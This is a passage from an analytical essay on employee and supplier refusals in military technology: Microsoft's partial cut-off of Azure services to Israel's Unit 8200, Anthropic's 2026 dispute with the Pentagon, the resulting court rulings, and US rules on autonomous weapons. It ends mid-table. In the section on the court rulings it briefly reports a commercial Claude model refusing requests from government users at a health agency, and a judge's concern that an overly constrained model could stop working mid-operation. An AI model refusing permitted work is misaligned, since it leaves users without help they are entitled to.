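One customer within the ministry was Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Nadella at Microsoft's headquarters to discuss moving large amounts of intelligence data to Azure, the company's cloud. *The Guardian* later reported that the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated area of Azure that Microsoft engineers had helped to build. Intelligence officers could play the calls back, and three sources in the unit said that the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Israel's AI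 systems that propose targets belong to the army, not to Microsoft.

No Azure for Apartheid, a group founded by former Microsoft employees, was campaigning against all the company's contracts with the Israeli military well before this report. According to Fortune, an Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. That spring, Microsoft dismissed two engineers who had disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration, and protesters interrupted Nadella at its developer conference. Globes puts the number of protesting current and former employees at about 15,000, which would far exceed the number who signed the Maven petition and is probably a mistake.

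The company responded to its employees, but not as they wanted. In a statement of 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said that their concerns had led it to carry out an internal review and hire an outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees, it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms. Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, because other companies ran it.

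*The Guardian* published its investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

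Covington's lawyers did not look at the recordings because Microsoft does not open customers' content in such investigations. They worked instead from Microsoft's own accounts, documents, emails and messages. Microsoft did not publicly rule on all of the newspaper's allegations about the ministry. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, explains that the company gave Israeli officials a chance to show that the services had complied with its terms. Covington's factual findings did not change after September.

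### What the protesters contributed

The sequence of events makes *The Guardian*'s reporting the most likely trigger. Months of protest had led to a review that cleared the company, while a detailed article led to a second review in nine days and a cut-off in seven weeks. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access". *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, also concludes that journalism and the legal review prompted Microsoft to act, and that criticism from staff did not.

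That may be too dismissive of employees. *The Guardian* worked partly from leaked Microsoft files, so someone with access to them must have helped, though it is unclear whether that person was connected to the campaign. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) credits pressure from employees, investors and human rights groups. In late August protesters occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed two employees who had taken part. Covington's review had already begun, so the occupation cannot have caused it, but the protest did make it harder for Microsoft to end the matter quietly. Smith announced the decision in an email to staff that began by acknowledging how many of them cared about the subject.

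The terms of service gave Microsoft a reason it could defend to other customers, because it was enforcing a rule that already applied to everyone and did not have to judge the war or declare the Israeli army an unacceptable client. But the rule had been in force throughout the years when the unit was storing recordings in Azure, and it had no effect until somebody produced evidence.

IHRB suspects that the first review failed partly because the Israeli staff who knew most, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, withheld information. IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice centre in Seattle, points out in a shareholder proposal to Microsoft that the press, not the company's own human rights checks, found the misuse.

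Microsoft also had a legal motive. The recordings were on servers in Europe, where privacy law is strict, and both Globes and IHRB report that the company feared prosecution or fines there. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* calls this a business problem as well as an ideological one. The legal risk did not depend on the protests, so Microsoft would probably have opened an investigation without them once the newspaper had made the matter public. It might have acted more slowly, though, or told the public less.

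### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data before Microsoft acted. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* reports that, according to *The Guardian*'s sources, a Dutch data centre had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls, which appeared to have left the country within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered questions about this, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

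If the sources are right, Microsoft disabled the storage after the unit had emptied it. The unit would still have lost Microsoft's tools for searching and analysing the calls. Israel Hayom, citing analysts, said that changing suppliers would take time and effort and might temporarily make intelligence analysis less efficient, including the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza. It said the change was unlikely to paralyse the unit's intelligence gathering.

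The army had also expected a cut-off like this. More than two months earlier, at a briefing, a journalist asked whether it was ready for American companies to stop supplying services under pressure. A senior officer replied "Of course", according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*. An officer was unlikely to give any other answer, but moving thousands of terabytes in a few days would have been difficult without preparation.

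No one has published a measurement of what the unit lost. Strike counts would not show it, because a ceasefire in Gaza took effect on 10 October 2025, two weeks after the cut-off, and would have reduced strikes whatever Microsoft did. Outsiders also cannot tell how long the change of supplier took, because the date on which the unit regained equivalent tools is secret. The available evidence suggests that analysts searched the calls less efficiently for some weeks or months, but it gives no reason to think that the unit stopped intercepting calls or lost the archive.

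The wider move away from Microsoft is better documented. In May 2026 Globes reported estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in recent months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as office software. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Israeli officials had been encouraging public bodies to use Nimbus since 2021. But the Defence Ministry had previously been slow to leave Microsoft, so the dispute probably sped up the move.

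A supplier's refusal therefore moved military work towards companies with less freedom to refuse. Globes also reports that Google's and Amazon's agreements let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's do. Israel Hayom thought the episode supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should make more of its own security technology, which would prevent foreign companies' staff from interfering with the work. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, noted that this dependence also lets private companies use "kill switches" to limit a state's surveillance. Cutting off a service in this way is most effective the first time, before the customer has arranged an alternative.

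### Microsoft and Israel in 2026

Microsoft widened its inquiry after the cut-off. In spring 2026 a team from headquarters went to Israel to examine how the local sales office had dealt with the Defence Ministry, and whether other units had broken the terms. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left at the end of May, as did several other managers. Globes reported that Microsoft's French subsidiary would temporarily run the Israeli one, though company sources denied this to Ynetnews. In August Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli operation.

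No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its own actions by announcing Haimovich's exit as an ordinary departure (The National, 2026). The group had wanted the company to leave, not to change its local manager, and it kept protesting. Activists demonstrated outside Microsoft's developer conference in San Francisco in June, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. A technician in Italy then resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to join a workers' "intifada", the Israeli news site Ynet reported on 1 July.

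Shareholder pressure was no more successful. Sixty investors had asked for a report on human rights risks, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would vote for such a proposal. But in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks (The National, 2026). IPJC's proposal the following July showed that some investors considered the matter unresolved.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its final report, which promised five changes:

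- a stricter review of national security contracts before signing;
- a closer look at how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States;
- regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change;
- clearer guidance for staff on acceptable uses;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The first two address the reason the May 2025 review failed, which was that local employees with clearances knew things that headquarters did not. If Microsoft carries them out, later customers may have to meet conditions before signing that Unit 8200 did not. But the company has not published the criteria, and it still sells software, Azure and AI to the Israeli ministry. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

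### Why this protest got further than the others

The table compares the three contracts.

| | IVAS | Nimbus | Azure for Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | US Army | Israeli government | Israeli military intelligence |
| Supplier | Microsoft, then Anduril | Google and Amazon | Microsoft |
| Protesters' demand | End the contract and all weapons work | End the contract | End all work for the Israeli military |
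| Breach of the supplier's terms | None alleged | None that the companies have acknowledged | Evidence from the company's own review |
| Supplier's response | Refused | Refused; Google dismissed about 50 people | Cut some services to one unit |
| Effect on the armed forces | None from the protest | None known | Change of supplier, perhaps a brief loss of efficiency |

The most important difference between the two cases is the documented breach in the Israeli one. Employees who opposed IVAS, the Army headset, objected to its use in combat. Microsoft had agreed to build it for that purpose, so no inquiry could have found that the Army was misusing it by using it in combat. In the Israeli case, the question was whether a customer had stored mass surveillance data against the rules, and Microsoft's lawyers could answer that from the company's own records.

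A foreign customer was also easier to refuse. Nadella had defended IVAS as work for the institutions of an elected government, and Israel has an elected government too, so principle alone doesn't explain why Microsoft treated the two customers differently. The Pentagon was a much larger client, and the United States can punish an American company in ways that Israel cannot. Microsoft still had a lot to lose in Israel, where it has one of its three strategic development centres. Yet Google and Amazon had the same customer and did nothing, so having a foreign customer at most makes refusal more likely.

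The remedy was narrow enough for both sides to accept. Microsoft ended some of one unit's subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including the cybersecurity work that Smith exempted. Ynetnews stresses that the company imposed no further sanctions on the army. The protesters wanted a complete withdrawal, which would have cost Microsoft far more and required it to argue that supplying the Israeli military was wrong in itself.

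These conditions seldom occur together, and the first depends on outsiders learning what happens inside a secret system. In Microsoft's case, they learned it from leaked files and from intelligence officers willing to talk. According to *The Guardian*, the Nimbus contract would not let the companies suspend the service even with that evidence. If Unit 8200 had kept its recordings on Nimbus from the start, the same article would probably have led to more protests, but the companies would not have cut off the service.

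## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's change of supplier in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for every purpose the law allows. Claude was then the only advanced model the Pentagon had cleared for classified work. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using it, and the Pentagon took about seven months to move its classified work to models from other companies, which accepted looser terms. During those months American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. No operation is known to have suffered from the change.

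This case comes closest to an experiment on how much a supplier's refusal disrupts a military AI programme, because Claude was already in use and court papers date most of the steps. The experiment is flawed, though, because Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude under two limits that had always been in its terms, and the Pentagon chose to remove it. The seven months therefore show how much disruption the Pentagon would accept to be rid of those limits. A supplier that simply stopped work might do more damage.

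### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. They got it through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, and it was the first model of its kind to run on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Most of the other known details come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI had similar agreements, but their models were not yet on classified networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic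 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Anthropic's terms for these customers were looser than its ordinary ones. They permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract protected these two limits, because Anthropic could not see what soldiers asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

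Officials knew how much they depended on one company. In mid-February, one conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk and later called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders (Fortune, 2026).

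### From negotiation to ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025 over a new use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

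On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The argument then became public, as Amodei published a long essay that month on AI abuses by democracies and discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites a source who said that senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed the chance of a public fight.

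Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never claim a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel production it considers essential. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

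Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

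The formal finding followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent a memo ordering its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The memo is dated 5 March in Lin's ruling but 6 March in the appeals court's opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

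Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin. Challenges under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The table shows the court cases alongside the removal of Claude. The dates of the cases come mainly from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record in the litigation database Clearinghouse.

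| 2026 | In the courts | In the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 March | | Order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington | |
| 26 March | Lin suspends Trump's and Hegseth's bans and the designation under the 2010 law | Remains free to change supplier |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law | |
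| 1 May | | Agreements with eight other companies |
| Early June | | Tests of OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down both bans and the designation under the 2010 law | Trump's six months run out |
| 10 September | | Michael says about 90 per cent of classified work has moved |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the 2018 law by 2–1 | |
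| Early October | | Officials say the Pentagon no longer uses Claude |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | |
| 20 November | Request still undecided | |

None of these rulings stopped the removal. Lin's March order stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained that the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts, though other federal agencies could resume using it.

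### Who decides on lawful uses

The government's main argument was about accountability. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of software the armed forces depend on reserves control over lawful uses of it.

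Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The phone call is the better example, because no commander would want to wait for a software company to answer. The complaint about the raid is weaker, because there is no record of whether the executive doubted the operation's legality or only Claude's ability to help with it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

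Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but claimed that a manufacturer knows what its product can safely do. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon can already lawfully gather social media posts and gun permits, and an AI model could combine them into files on millions of people.

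Reliability is a good argument for the limit on weapons. Stating what a product can safely do is not a veto, just as it is not a veto when a maker of aircraft parts specifies the loads they can bear. The surveillance limit depends more on a view about what the law should forbid, and the Pentagon says such judgements belong to elected officials. But Anthropic also raised a reliability concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

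The Pentagon weakened its case by saying it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have restricted it very little in practice. The dispute was over who could set them, which explains why neither side would accept wording that left the other's principle intact.

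Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a company that remains a supplier may attach conditions to lawful uses, and over how far the government may go in punishing one that tries. The courts dealt mostly with the punishment. Neither side disputed that a company can refuse to sell or that the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

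### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. No law, she found, allowed him to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

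The government's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic.

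Government lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same finding. Lin did not believe them, because the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and given it clearances for two years while the limits were in force, and because nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the talks became public. She inferred that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company, which seems the most natural reading of Michael's email of 4 March.

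The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the designation under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

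This worry is harder to dismiss than the one about sabotage, because a model can refuse a request as a result of its training even if its maker never touches it again. But the refusals that Lin's ruling describes took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and military users had the specially adapted Claude Gov.

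The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It left the balancing of risks to the president and the defence secretary.

The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2010 law refers to an adversary, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the majority did not have to treat Anthropic as an enemy. Critics think the majority read the 2018 law too broadly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words show what threats it had in mind.

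Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. (Clearinghouse's summary omits the "not", evidently by mistake.) She had criticised the designation at the May hearing, while Katsas and Rao questioned whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

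In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, seventeen former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that no other court can revisit a decision under the 2018 law, so this ruling applies nationwide. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

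A victory would matter a good deal to Anthropic's reputation and to other contractors, but it probably wouldn't make the Pentagon use Claude again, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier.

### OpenAI's deal and its revision

The Pentagon had replacements within days. xAI agreed to the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February. A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and that the companies might fear a staff revolt like Google's over Maven.

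Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's Pentagon contract protected the same principles Anthropic had fought for, but the wording OpenAI published was weaker. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to those rules as they stood, so later changes to them would not loosen it. In a memo to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

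Customers reacted at once. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Claude topped Apple's list of free apps. OpenAI employees had already joined Google staff in a February letter supporting Anthropic, and employees of both companies later filed a joint brief for it in the D.C. Circuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than they got.

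On 2 March Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced additions to it:

- The Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- That ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which the law otherwise allows.
- Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency may not use the service unless the two sides first amend the contract.

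The additions did not change the terms on weapons. They also work only to the extent that someone can check compliance, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental. Still, the second addition closed much of the gap that Anthropic had complained about, and opponents won it in three days. Kalinowski resigned after Altman announced the changes, so her departure cannot have caused them. The customers and the staff letters probably did, though their influence cannot be separated.

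The Pentagon thus accepted from OpenAI something close to one of the two limits for which it had just punished Anthropic. Its defenders can argue that OpenAI's clause refers to existing law and so gives no private company a veto, but the ban on using purchased data goes further than existing law. The episode fits Lin's view that Anthropic's public defiance mattered more than the substance of its terms. Nothing suggests that the backlash delayed OpenAI's entry into classified systems. Of the five kinds of constraint, the backlash imposed only one, a change in the conditions of the work.

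### How long the change took, and what it cost

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and American forces used Claude in it. McNamee, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the military would keep Claude in the Maven Smart System until a replacement was ready. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites similar reports from CBS News. Anthropic did not try to stop the military from using Claude, and Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

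To replace Claude, Palantir had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of its software, a person familiar with the work told Reuters for *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). In *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, 吳 (2026) reports that a former defence official told the BBC such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration is painful. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in the spring that engineers had started on the replacements and would have them ready "very soon", according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

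The official deadline passed in early September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) gave a different account, based on the BBC's sources. It reported in early October that the Pentagon had only just stopped using Claude, which it had used to analyse intelligence through Maven. The BBC said Claude was still in Maven in late September. According to 吳's summary of the report, its last use, which included operations against Iran, was at the start of October.

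Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have finished a version of Maven that ran on other models by the summer, while some commands kept using the old one until the last moment. Michael also had a reason to make the change look easy. The government was telling a court that Claude was dangerous, so it would have been awkward to admit that commanders were still using it to plan strikes. The BBC's account is more detailed on this point and its sources had less to gain, so Claude probably stayed in Maven for about seven months after the ban. If Michael was right, Maven changed models in perhaps four or five months.

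None of these figures measures time that troops spent without a tool. The Pentagon kept the old model running until the new ones worked, so nobody has reported a gap. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Palantir sells the system, so Sankar was unlikely to say otherwise, but no user has publicly contradicted him.

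Engineers at Palantir and other contractors spent months rebuilding what already worked, when they would otherwise have been improving it. Nobody has published what this cost or which improvements it delayed. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had faced terminated contracts and disrupted work, and had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. If the change of supplier delayed military AI at all, it did so by making features arrive later, and outsiders have no schedule to check them against.

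The public learned what users thought of the replacements mostly through Michael. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The comparison may be unfair, because soldiers were probably comparing new models with an old one. A model does not change once it is installed, and updating Claude would have required Anthropic to supply a complete new version and the Pentagon to test it, which is hard to imagine during the phase-out.

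An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less impressed. The official pays for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes with it at home achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, and did not compare the models themselves. GenAI.mil is also unclassified and never had Claude, so the remark is little evidence about Maven. It does show that a department can have several leading models and still use them badly.

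Anthropic's losses are easier to see, though most of the figures are its own. It told Lin's court that the full ban could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in its order of 8 April. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and weighed it against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

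### Eight suppliers instead of one

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. All the agreements covered any lawful operational use. The Pentagon had depended on Claude alone in February, but it had several alternatives in service by the time it finished removing Claude.

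Michael, who wants the Pentagon to use several models at once, said in September that relying on one had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any company might fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon had paid four companies in July 2025 to develop military uses of AI, so it would probably have moved to several models without the dispute, but more slowly. Anthropic's refusal seems to have sped up the spread of other companies' models through classified systems, which opponents of military AI might see as the opposite of what they wanted.

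The policy makes a future refusal less effective, because a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms now competes with others already cleared to do the same work, and Palantir has practice replacing one model with another. However, not all eight companies are alternatives to one another. Amazon and Oracle are on the list mainly to host other companies' software, and the leading models come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Nvidia and Reflection work on open models, which a customer can run without the maker's ongoing consent. If open models become good enough, they would be the safest choice for an army that fears refusals.

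Punishment may deter companies from limiting their products more than competition does. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. A company considering such a limit must now weigh the loss of all its defence work as well as the contract in question. Google accepted the same language two months after the designation.

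Anthropic's own position shows the limits of this threat. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering to selected organisations to find and repair software flaws. Amodei held talks at the White House that pleased both sides, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. The government was willing to deal with a company it had branded a security risk when that company had something nobody else could supply. Until February, nobody else could supply a substitute for Claude on classified networks either.

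## Rules on autonomous weapons in Washington and Geneva

Anthropic tried to put a limit on autonomous weapons into its contract because American law had none. In polls, large majorities say a person should make every final decision to kill, but by early December 2026 neither Congress nor any treaty had required this. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on such weapons. On 21 November the members of a UN convention in Geneva agreed to draft international rules by 2028, but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

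### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that dates from November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) uses the same phrase, and neither version defines "appropriate".

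Human judgement in this sense is a looser requirement than human approval. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it does not require a "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who must act before a weapon can attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

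The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and autonomous if it can select targets itself. If an officer sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds there, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, because the officer has specified only a type of tank. The Pentagon may build and use such a drone, but normally only after a special review.

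The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before troops get the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator for instructions. They also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the results of realistic tests, and a legal review.

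Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, and neither do defences that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect a base or a ship, provided that an operator supervises them and can stop them. The directive does not apply to mines, although they also go off without anyone's approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

These rules affect how engineers design weapons, but public opposition probably did not produce them. The department's stated aim was to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the commander did not mean to hit. Commanders want to avoid those whatever voters think. The directive came out the year before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, so the campaign cannot have caused it, though earlier criticism may have had some influence. The 2023 revision followed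 ten years of campaigning, but an official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change".

AI companies now rely on the directive too. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans autonomous weapons only as far as existing rules do. That clause prevents rather little, because the directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, which it can do without a vote in Congress. The new requirements could be looser or stricter.

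### What Congress has added

Congress has passed three laws on the directive since its 2023 revision, all in the annual defence acts that set policy for the armed forces. Each requires the Pentagon to give information to the congressional defence committees. The table combines a list from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* with the text of the newest law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, from AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

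| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
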